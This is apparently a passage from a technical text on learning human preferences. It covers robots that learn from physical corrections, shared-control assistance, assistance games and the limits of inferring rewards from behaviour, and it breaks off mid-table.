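Robot arms that work near people usually yield to a push and go back to their original path when the person lets go. The person then has to push again. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed treating the push as evidence about a reward that only the person knows. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, develop the idea further and write the reward as

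$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ contains the task's features, $\theta$ their weights, and $u_h$ is the force the person applies. The last term penalises pushing, because the person would prefer a robot that needed no help.

Ideally, the robot would track the probability of every possible $\theta$ and plan with all of them in mind. That takes too long for an arm in motion, so the researchers use an approximation that keeps a single estimate of $\theta$ and works with whole trajectories. Suppose the arm is carrying a mug across a table through five points, all 30 cm high, and someone presses it down by 10 cm at the third. The robot then does the following:

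1. It bends the rest of the path to fit. The endpoints stay where they are, and a simple smoothing rule lowers the second and fourth points by 5 cm.
2. It totals each feature along both paths. The heights added up to 1.5 m before the push and add up to 1.3 m after it.
3. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{bent path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the feature total and $\alpha$ the step size. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight on height falls by 0.2.
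4. It plans the remaining movement again with the new weights.

The third step resembles the maximum-entropy gradient, but it uses the bent path instead of the recorded trips and the planned path instead of the model's average. It can also be read as a search for weights that favour the bent path over the planned one, with a penalty for moving far from the robot's old weights.

Since the robot has learned a reward and not just a new path, it will also carry the mug lower over a second table. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found that this method beat both a robot that only yielded to pushes and one that changed its path without learning, and did almost as well as a much slower, more complete calculation. They also ran two user studies with a seven-jointed arm that began with the wrong objective. In the first, participants taught the arm the task by pushing it, and preferred it to an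 arm that didn't learn.

People find it hard to change only one feature of such an arm's motion, though. Suppose the downward push also moves the mug closer to a laptop, reducing the total distance from it by 0.1 m. The update then lowers the weight on that distance by 0.1, and the robot learns that the person prefers the mug near the laptop. The researchers call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they update only the feature that the person was most likely trying to correct, which here is height. But if the person also wanted the mug nearer the laptop, the robot now ignores that part of the correction. The reward inferred from the same push therefore depends on which update rule the designers chose.

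Someone might also push the robot more than once, lifting the mug as it approaches the laptop and pressing it down again on the other side. If the two pushes are equally large, the update in step 3 raises the weight on height and then lowers it by the same amount, leaving it unchanged. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that successive corrections are connected and that learning from them one at a time misses this. Together, the two pushes mean that the mug should be high over the laptop and low elsewhere. The robot can learn this only if one of its features can express it.

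### When the robot lacks the right feature

Suppose the robot's only features are the mug's height and tilt, and someone pushes the mug sideways, away from the laptop. No weighting of height and tilt explains the push. If the mug also happens to rise by 2 cm, the robot wrongly infers that the person prefers the mug higher.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) uses the rationality coefficient to detect this. The robot estimates both $\beta$ and the weights from the push. A low $\beta$ means that the push looks close to random under every reward the robot can represent. If $\beta$ falls below a set threshold, the robot stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature. Here $\beta$ measures how well the robot's features can account for what the person did, whereas in the commuter example it described the person. A clumsy push could also lower $\beta$,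 and the robot might then ask someone to teach it a feature that doesn't exist.

To teach the feature, the person gives several "feature traces". For distance from the laptop, they start with the mug directly above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. A neural network learns to output a number that falls steadily along each trace. This uses the person's time efficiently, because any two positions on a trace show which should have the higher value. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the study, contains 741 such pairs. The robot then adds the feature to its list, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and updates its reward.

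In three tasks with one missing feature each, the researchers compared this method with a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL that learned from full demonstrations. The rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more positions on average. They then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. The resulting features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to a random network's. Rewards built on them still beat those from the demonstration method, even though that method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm.

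All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. So the study shows that people can teach a feature that has been described to them, but not that someone who pushes a mug away on instinct could work out which feature the robot was missing. A vague feature such as comfort would presumably be harder to teach than distance.

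### Takeovers and silence

A person can also take control away from the machine. This is similar to switching a robot off, which is in the table above, but a takeover reveals more because the system also sees what the person does instead. Suppose the commuter's car drives itself and is heading for the fast road. The commuter can let it drive, which counts as choosing the fast road, or take the wheel and go by the river. Taking over is a nuisance, so we give it a penalty of 0.5, much like the effort penalty for pushing an arm.

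With the same two possibilities as before and $\beta = 1$, the probability of a takeover is 0.59 if the scenic road is better and 0.21 if the fast road is better. A takeover therefore raises the observer's belief in the scenic road from 50% to 74%, slightly more than the 70% from a comparison, because taking over required some effort from the commuter.

The probability that the commuter does nothing is 0.41 if they prefer the scenic road and 0.79 if they prefer the fast one, so doing nothing lowers the belief that they prefer the scenic road to 34%. Not intervening is therefore evidence too, but only if the commuter was paying attention and knew they could take over. Suppose they look up from their phone on one morning in five. The probabilities of doing nothing are then 0.88 and 0.96, so the belief only falls to 48%. A takeover still raises it to 74%, since a commuter who takes over must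 have been paying attention.

This becomes a serious problem when a system runs for a long time, because each morning without a takeover adds to the apparent evidence. After ten such mornings, an observer who assumed the commuter was always watching would put the odds at about 680 to 1 in favour of the fast road. If the commuter was watching only one morning in five, the correct odds are about 2.3 to 1.

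An attentive person's silence suggests that the available improvement wasn't worth the effort of stepping in, but not that the system's behaviour was the best possible. It also doesn't show which parts of that behaviour the person liked, or how they would feel about a third road that neither the car nor the commuter considered.

### Counting surprises

The learning procedure in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) includes a threshold for intervening. A system does a series of tasks for the same person, and the reward in each task has two parts. The first part is specific to the task and known to the system, such as points for parallel parking. The second part, $\theta_*$, is personal to the individual and stays the same across tasks. It might include a penalty for boxing in the neighbours' cars.

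The system proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person says nothing. Otherwise the proposal counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the best policy. The aim is to keep the total number of surprises low.

The algorithm keeps a region, shaped like a stretched sphere, that contains every $\theta_*$ still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. A surprise proves that the true reward lies on a particular side of a plane through that centre. The algorithm discards the other half and fits a new, smaller region around what remains. It learns nothing from silence. Each surprise shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion, and a small area around the true reward always survives, so the surprises must eventually run out. With $d$ unknown numbers in the reward, there can be at most

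$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

of them. In a world of 11 states, $d$ is 10, because only differences in reward matter and one state's reward can be fixed at zero. If all the rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and the tolerance is an average of 0.1 per step, the formula allows about 1,065 surprises, however many tasks there are.

That is a worst case, and a system that meets similar tasks every day may have very few surprises but also learn very little. If the task never changes, one demonstration is enough for the system to get it right from then on, but most of $\theta_*$ remains unknown. Amin and colleagues also prove that the worst case for any algorithm grows at least in proportion to $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

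The system needs far fewer demonstrations if it can choose the tasks. Suppose it could charge a toll on the scenic road, in the same units as reward, and knew that the road's advantage lay between $-1$ and 1. It would first observe which road the commuter takes with no toll. If they take the scenic one, it would try a toll of 0.5, then 0.75 if they still take it or 0.25 if they don't. Four observed choices are enough to estimate the advantage to within 0.1. The proof applies this search to every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states. The toll is also a calibration reward, so it fixes the scale of the inferred reward.

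Both results hold only if the person always demonstrates the best policy. The commuter from earlier takes the fast road on three mornings in ten. If the toll-free test fell on one of those mornings, the search would discard every positive value, including the true one, and no later answer could restore it. A Boltzmann observer would become less confident in the true value but could recover with later answers.

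Amin and colleagues also consider a person who can show only one trajectory at a time. The person starts from the exact state where the system went wrong, much as in a takeover. If they started the task over, they might never reach that state, and the demonstration could be irrelevant to the mistake.

### Choosing what to ask

A system can save the person's time by asking for only part of a demonstration. In subgoal supervision, the person first gives some full demonstrations and marks important states along the way, such as the doorway between two rooms. The system then practises each stretch between these subgoals and asks for help only where it struggles. If it has trouble with one of five equally long stretches, it needs only a fifth of a new demonstration. On simulated path-planning problems, this approach needed only a fraction of the demonstration data that standard IRL did. However,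 the person has to know the subgoals, and the saving would be smaller for a task that doesn't divide neatly.

A system may also need to ask because a demonstration leaves something unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup, keeps it upright every time, but passes the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop. Or perhaps they do and were concentrating on the cup. The researchers give each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

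$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

The data depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, so the commuter's problem arises again for each feature. If the product is near zero, either the person is indifferent to the feature ($\theta_i$ is near zero) or they weren't paying attention to it ($\beta_i$ is near zero).

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulated demonstrators to judge how much variation is normal. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns the reward, it gives the flagged feature a low $\beta$ in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. The researchers tune these two values on simulated people and assign them according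 to what the robot asked, without estimating how carefully anyone behaved.

They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant taught the robot in three ways: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. In each condition they gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's learned behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best:

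| What the participant received | How the robot weighted the demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Equally | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's attempt | Equally | −0.016 |
| An explanation | Equally | −0.017 |
| An explanation | By feature, with separate $\beta$ values | +0.021 |

The explanation helped only when combined with the weighting. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, and most participants did report concentrating on the feature the robot had named. But the improvement is about 2% of the scale, and it depends on an assumption about attention that the robot doesn't check.

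The study also didn't test the ambiguity that motivated it. The researchers told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The explanation also always named the right feature. Participants didn't find the explanations less work or clearly prefer them. Five chose the explanation, five chose the robot's attempt and two chose no guidance.

In some of the simulations, a language model (GPT-5.2) first removed features that it judged a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This reduces pointless questions, but someone with an unusual concern might never be asked about it.

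Park and Collins face a different obstacle with their assistive robot, which can't produce a physical outcome on demand. The most useful question would compare two particular outcomes, but if the robot predicts a policy's effect on the wearer poorly, the trial may end up comparing different ones.

Their solution is to judge each possible trial by its effect on later questions. The robot keeps a set of policies that it can't yet confidently rank against the current one. For each candidate trial, it simulates the likely outcomes and answers, updates both of its models accordingly, and calculates how much uncertainty about that set would remain. It then runs the trial that should remove the most. The researchers compared this with choosing trials at random and with a standard method that picks the comparison expected to reveal most about the reward. They counted the comparisons needed before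 the model mispredicted only 10% of new preferences, and assumed two minutes for each:

| How the robot chose its trials | Comparisons needed | Time with the user |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Most informative about the reward | 563 | 19 hours |
| Looking ahead to later questions | 413 | 14 hours |

Fourteen hours is still a long time to wear an exoskeleton. The total is high partly because the test included many pairs that the simulated user valued almost equally. For pairs with a moderate or large difference, about 50 comparisons, or under two hours, were enough. Which figure matters depends on the purpose, since someone choosing a comfortable walking setting may not care about a difference they can barely feel.

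The simulations also tested what happens when designers measure the wrong outcomes. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about sharply increased the errors, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Park and Collins therefore suggest keeping any outcome that might matter to the user, but not adding measurements indiscriminately. They also caution that 10% is a benchmark for simulations, and that a realistic target for a human user would depend on how consistently they answer.

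## How does a machine share control with a person whose goal it must infer?

In shared autonomy, a person's input and a machine's assistance jointly determine what a device does. Someone comparing exoskeleton settings can spend hours teaching the machine, but a person steering a robot arm towards a cup with a joystick needs help within seconds, while the arm is still moving. The robot therefore has to infer the goal from an unfinished movement, and its help changes the rest of that movement.

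### Two cups and a joystick

Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand on a table, and the machine starts with a 50% chance that the person wants each one. The person nudges the joystick towards the red cup. If, under the machine's model of human behaviour, someone who wants the red cup is three times as likely to make that nudge as someone who wants the blue cup, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on red by three. The probability that the person wants the red cup rises to 75%. A second such nudge raises it to 90%, and a third to about 96%.

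This is IRL with only two candidate rewards, one for each cup. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) get the likelihoods from the maximum-entropy model, with a separate cost function for each goal. They count only the joystick inputs as evidence, not the path of the arm. When the machine is already helping with the red cup, it causes part of the arm's movement toward that cup. If it treated this movement as evidence, its own help would make it more confident that the person wants the red cup.

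The machine also has to act before it knows the goal. Javdani and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP in which the planner cannot see part of the state (here, the goal). Solving it exactly is generally impractical, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the goal will become known one step from now. The machine can then value each action separately for each goal and average the values by its belief:

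$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,u,a).$$

Here $x$ is the position of the arm, $u$ is the person's input, $b(g)$ is the belief in goal $g$, and $Q_g$ is the value of action $a$ if $g$ is the right goal.

Suppose the cups are 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 30 cm to the left and the red one 30 cm to the right. Either cup alone would call for moving straight at it. Averaging those two directions by belief gives the following assistance, as a share of full speed:

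| Belief in the red cup | Speed forwards | Speed towards the red side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The arm moves forward from the start because that helps with both cups. If the hand were directly between them, the two directions would cancel at a belief of 0.5, and the machine would wait for the person to move.

Hindsight optimisation never moves the arm just to learn more about the person's goal, because it assumes that the goal is about to become clear. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person is supplying inputs anyway. They also expect that people would be frustrated if the machine steered the arm to wherever their next input would be most informative.

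### Blending two plans

The main alternative is policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in *A policy blending formalism for shared control* (2013). The machine predicts the single most likely goal, plans an action $a$ for it, and mixes $a$ with the person's action $u$. In the simplest form, the machine executes $(1-\alpha)u + \alpha a$, where $\alpha$ grows with its confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older methods amount to blending with a particular rule for $\alpha$. For example, if the machine takes over once it is confident enough, $\alpha$ switches from 0 to 1.

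Blending is simple and fast, and it has worked well in many experiments, but the help can arrive late. In the comparison by Javdani and colleagues, confidence depended on the distance to the nearest target and was zero beyond a cut-off. With a cut-off of 40 cm, the hand in the two-cups example would start 50 cm from both cups and get no help until it came within 40 cm of one.

Mixing can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If a jug stands in the way, and the person steers round it to the left while the machine plans to pass on the right, the average of the two paths runs into the jug. Hindsight optimisation takes the person's action into account when choosing the machine's, so it can avoid this if its cost function penalises collisions, though the one that Javdani and colleagues tested did not.

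### Faster, but not always better liked

In a study comparing hindsight optimisation with blending, 10 people, all with robotics experience, used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks significantly less. Yet when they rated how much they would like to use each system on a seven-point scale, blending averaged 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. They also leaned towards blending when asked to choose between the two. Neither preference result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people prefer blending, but it offers no sign that participants preferred the faster system.

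Participants noticed the speed, but one of them disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and only corrected its choice of object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements.

The result changed when Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested a harder task in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. They asked 23 able-bodied people to use a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The arm can move in six ways, but the joystick controls only two at a time, so the user must keep switching modes. The study compared direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

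Blending assisted users only 31% of the time, and its predictor took 29 seconds on average to reach the confidence needed to start. By then, users had done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. Hindsight optimisation could turn the fork immediately because every bite required it. Users completed the task more often and faster with it than with blending, and this time they also ranked it higher.

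People still felt less in control with each increase in autonomy. They tended to prefer direct control to full autonomy, even though direct control was worse on every objective measure. One participant called full autonomy the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

In both studies, the designers wrote the user's cost function by hand, and it depended only on the distance to the target, so it could not represent a wish to stay in control. When a participant pushed against the arm, the machine could only treat the push as evidence about which object they wanted.

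### What the person is steering

Javdani and colleagues assume that people move the joystick as they would without assistance. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, point to evidence that people explore how the assistance behaves and adjust to it. They therefore analyse the assistance as a machine that the person has to control, without modelling the person.

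One problem Aronson and Short find is that the machine's confidence in a goal can grow without limit. Ten nudges towards the red cup put the odds on red at 59,049 to 1. If the person then decides they want the blue cup, it takes ten nudges towards blue to return to even odds. Aronson and Short suggest making the machine gradually forget, by multiplying its old log-odds by a number below 1 at each step. With 0.8, the odds on red can never exceed 243 to 1, and four nudges towards blue are enough to make blue the more likely goal, however long the person had been heading for red. The machine would also lose confidence whenever the person paused.

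The assistance also limits where the arm can go. In open space, if only the machine's action moves the arm, the machine always pulls the hand towards the straight line between the two cups. The person can only shift the point on that line where the hand would settle. At a belief of 0.75 in red, that point is three-quarters of the way to the red cup. If the person wants a spoon that isn't on the machine's list of goals, no joystick movement will take the hand to it. (Javdani and colleagues add the person's own input to the assistance, so their users could push away from the line, but only by working against the machine.) Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest it may be one reason people were dissatisfied with a faster system. Their analysis is mathematical, and they leave testing their proposed changes to future user studies.

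A machine can also misjudge a person's goal because it doesn't know what the person can do. A shopper who never picks up a heavy jar may not want it, or may be unable to lift it. The robot in *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates both what the person wants and how likely each of their actions is to succeed. It also tracks what the person thinks the robot can do, and earns extra reward for correcting mistakes in that belief, for example by showing that it can't pick something up. In a shared shopping task with 28 participants, the approach earned higher rewards, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more.

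### Person and autopilot as two players

Control engineers usually describe the same situation with continuous steering instead of a list of goals. The helmsman from earlier, who steers by $u = -kx$, shows what changes when a machine joins in. Suppose his cost is $3x^2 + u^2$ and an autopilot adds its own steering, $-k_a x$. The helmsman's best response is to do less:

| Autopilot's $k_a$ | Helmsman's best $k$ | Cost weight inferred if the observer ignores the autopilot |
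|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

The helmsman's preferences are the same in every row, since the correct formula, $q = k^2 - 2(1-k_a)k$, gives 3 each time. An observer who forgot about the autopilot would conclude that the helmsman had started to prefer being off course.

The designer of the autopilot therefore has a circular problem. The best autopilot depends on the helmsman's cost, but the steering that reveals this cost changes whenever the autopilot does. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, handles this by repeating the inference while the system runs. He models person and controller as players in a linear-quadratic differential game. The system follows

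$$\dot{x} = Ax + B_a u_a + B_h u_h,$$

where $u_a$ and $u_h$ are the inputs of the automation and the human, and each player has a quadratic cost with its own weights, collected in matrices $Q$ and $R$. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can lower their own cost by changing only their own steering. The controller repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how strongly each player reacts to each error, using recent measurements and giving less weight to older ones.
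2. It finds the cost matrices under which those reactions would be an equilibrium. Costs of zero would always fit, as a reward of zero did for Ng and Russell, so a constraint excludes them.
3. It recalculates its own steering to suit the person it has just identified.

The third step minimises a separate overall objective that engineers set, rather than simply adopting the person's cost. Varga notes that the requirements behind this objective may come from management, customers or end users.

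He simulated a road-maintenance vehicle with a mechanical arm, where the operator moves the arm and the automation steers the vehicle. Halfway through a two-minute run, the simulated operator's weight on the arm's error fell from 50 to 0.5. The controller updated itself every second and increased its support. Its tracking error was about one-eleventh that of a controller that didn't adapt.

Varga says such a change might come from tiredness or fog. A tired operator presumably still wants the arm in the right place, but in the model, weaker steering can only mean that the operator cares less about accuracy. Extra support makes sense under either interpretation, but the inferred cost function wouldn't reliably show what the operator wants.

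Varga's experiment shows only that the method can run in real time. A human operator controlled a simulated arm with a joystick while the software ran 25 times a second, and followed the target path more closely with adaptation than without it. Varga gives no number of participants and no statistics. He calls the result a first proof of concept and plans a larger study. He also acknowledges that the method needs people to steer roughly optimally and does not account for how much they vary.

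A machine can also help without inferring the person's goal. The controller in Abu-Khalaf, Karaman and Rus's *Shared Linear Quadratic Regulation Control* (2019) adds a correction to the person's input and learns from how the whole system responds, with no model of how the person acts. It can adapt when the person's steering changes and take over completely if necessary. But its designers choose the weights in its objective, so it suits tasks where they already know what counts as good control, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

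### The assistance game

In Varga's game, person and machine may have different costs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game in which both receive exactly the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Their game, now usually called an assistance game, consists of:

- a set of world states $S$;
- a set of actions for the person, $A^H$, and another for the robot, $A^R$;
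- transition probabilities that depend on both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$;
- a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, paid to both players;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

At the start, the person learns $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. Both then act at every step and see what the other did. The robot aims to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own. If it infers that the person wants coffee, its goal is for the person to have coffee. The definition assumes that people know their own reward from the beginning, which often isn't true.

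The two-cups problem becomes an assistance game if $\theta$ is the cup the person wants. Unlike in hindsight optimisation, the person is a player who can choose an input partly to show the robot which cup they want. Someone who wants the red cup might first push the joystick straight to the right instead of diagonally towards the cup, which is a slightly worse route but makes their goal clearer.

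Games in which players hold private information are generally very hard to solve. Here only $\theta$ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a POMDP with a single planner. This planner is a coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$ but instructs both players. It tells the robot which action to take and gives the person a rule for choosing one, such as "push right if you want the red cup and left if you want the blue one". It then uses the person's action to update the belief about $\theta$. The hidden state contains only a world state and a value of $\theta$, and the players can act optimally knowing only the current world state and the robot's belief.

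The number of possible rules is still a problem. With five moves and ten possible rewards, there are $5^{10}$ rules, or nearly 10 million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to remove this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution. The method also allows for people who don't act perfectly rationally. In the larger problems it made solvable, the best strategy was for the person to teach and for the robot to interpret the person's actions as teaching.

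The optimal solution assumes that the two players agree on a joint strategy in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that nobody can program a person to follow one, so how real people and robots would reach compatible strategies remains an open question.

### Why a watched person should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to explain the case for teaching. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

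Suppose the robot assumes that the person simply makes whatever is most valuable at that moment. Two staples then tell it that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples. One of each tells it that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, so it makes 50 of each. For a person with $\theta = 0.49$, the outcomes are:

| What the person makes | Value of the person's items | What the robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
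|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Anyone with $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55) should make one of each. An observer who assumes people never sacrifice anything to teach would infer that everyone in that range values the two items exactly equally.

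Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A demonstrator that maximised reward went straight to the best place on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the demonstrator was teaching, it also visited other good places, and the robot then performed better. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same path. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment does not show how often people teach this way, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will.

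### Mistaking a person for a teacher

The robot may be unable to tell whether a person is teaching it or just doing the task. In the office-supplies game this doesn't matter, because the robot's best responses are the same in both cases. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that in any game where the person and robot share a payoff, it is safer for the robot to assume that the person is literal, meaning that they act without trying to teach.

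Suppose there is a 50% chance that a person likes red and blue cups equally and a 50% chance that they like only red ones. The robot watches them choose one cup and then decides what to do about the cupboard. Leaving it alone is worth 7 in both cases. Buying more blue cups is worth 10 if the person likes both colours and 0 if they like only red. Throwing out the blue cups is worth 10 if the person likes only red and −5 if they like both.

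A literal person who likes both colours picks red half the time. The robot's belief that a person who picks red likes only red is therefore two-thirds, and it should leave the cupboard alone. A teacher who likes both colours always picks blue, because red would be misleading. A robot that expects a teacher therefore takes a red cup as proof that the person likes only red, and throws out the blue ones. Either robot buys more blue cups if the person picks blue. The average results are:

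| The person is | The robot assumes they are | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 10 |
| Teaching | Literal | 8.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 7.75 |
| Literal | Teaching | 6.25 |

The order of the rows doesn't depend on these numbers, although some values can tie. The starting pair is a literal person and the robot that responds best to them. If the person begins to teach that robot, they do it because it raises the shared payoff, and if the robot then adapts to the teaching, the payoff can rise again but can't fall. Pairing the adapted robot with a literal person can't improve on the starting pair, because the original robot was already the best response to that person.

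So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is acting literally misses some of the benefit of being taught, but still does at least as well as it would with the person it expected. If it wrongly assumes the person is teaching, it reads meaning into choices that had none. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported the theorem and showed how sensitive the teaching assumption is to error. Assuming a teacher can still be the better choice, even though it is riskier. In the cupboard example, it gains 1.5 when right and loses 1.5 when wrong, so it helps on average if the person is more likely than not to be teaching.

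## Why can behaviour alone not separate wants from mistakes?

In the cupboard example, a robot that expected a teacher and a robot that didn't drew different conclusions from the same red cup. Watching more choices won't necessarily settle such a disagreement. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Behaviour alone doesn't do this, because many rewards fit it even when the observer knows exactly how the person turns a reward into choices. If the observer doesn't know that, any reward can be made to fit.

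### Many rewards, one behaviour

Suppose first that the observer knows the human model, in which the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. The observer also knows $\gamma$ and the road network, and has watched long enough to know the probability of every choice.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward still does not change behaviour if all trips have the same length, but if lengths differ, a positive constant favours longer trips. The scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous, because the observer knows $\beta$.

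Potential shaping is more troublesome. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adjusts the reward for every move by the change in potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trip the potentials in the middle cancel, so the adjustment depends only on where the trip starts and ends.

Suppose the scenic route has two legs that meet at a riverside junction. The first leg is worth 0.40 and the second 0.50, both legs of the fast route are worth 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The scenic route's return is $0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.85$, which gives the familiar 7 mornings in 10. If the junction has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0, the first leg gains 0.9 and the second loses 1. The return is still 0.85. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a diversion sends everyone from the first river leg onto the fast road, or if the commuter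 becomes less patient and $\gamma$ falls to 0.5:

| Potential at the junction | First leg | Second leg | Scenic share now | With the diversion | With $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| 1 | 1.30 | −0.50 | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| −1 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 70% | 38% | 56% |

The commuter likes both legs in the first row, only the first leg in the second row, and only the second leg in the third row. Today's behaviour fits all three rows, because anyone who drives the first leg has to drive the second.

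The diversion separates these rewards because each is attached to a choice of road, regardless of where that road leads. An observer could instead record a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, and shape them all. The three rewards would then agree on any road network, but some of the recorded rewards would be for moves nobody has made, and behaviour gives no evidence about those.

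Behaviour also reveals only the average reward over an action's possible results. Suppose a drawbridge is raised on half of all mornings. A driver who values the road across it at 1 when the bridge is down and −1 when it is up behaves the same as a driver who values it at 0 either way, until the city builds a fixed bridge. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call a change to the reward that preserves this average $S'$-redistribution. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

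This weakens the case for inferring a reward instead of copying the person. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard human models, even when correct, can guarantee the right optimal policy after a change in the transition probabilities or in $\gamma$. The guarantee holds only for a change of starting point. An observer who allows only rewards based on a few sensible features, such as minutes and river views, may still predict well on a new network, because that restriction supplies information the behaviour cannot.

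A person's mistakes can make their reward easier to infer. If a commuter always takes the better road, an observer learns only which road is better. If the commuter sometimes takes the worse one, the frequency of those mistakes also shows how much better the other road is. An observer with the correct Boltzmann model can therefore learn the ranking of every policy, while an observer who correctly assumes perfect choices generally can't.

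### When the human model is unknown too

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" to mean the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, habits and biases. If $p$ is the planner and $R$ the reward, the person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up. The observer must then infer $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

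Their first theorem is that any reward can appear in such a split. The proof takes one line. Let $p$ be a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, and $p$ then fits alongside every $R$. Behaviour therefore fixes only the combination of planner and reward, and three very different combinations fit the commuter equally well. The table also includes mornings when roadworks add ten minutes to the scenic route:

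| Planner | Reward | Scenic share, normally | Scenic share, roadworks | Road that is better for the commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 1$ | Scenic better by 0.85; the delay costs 0.5 | 70% | 59% | Scenic |
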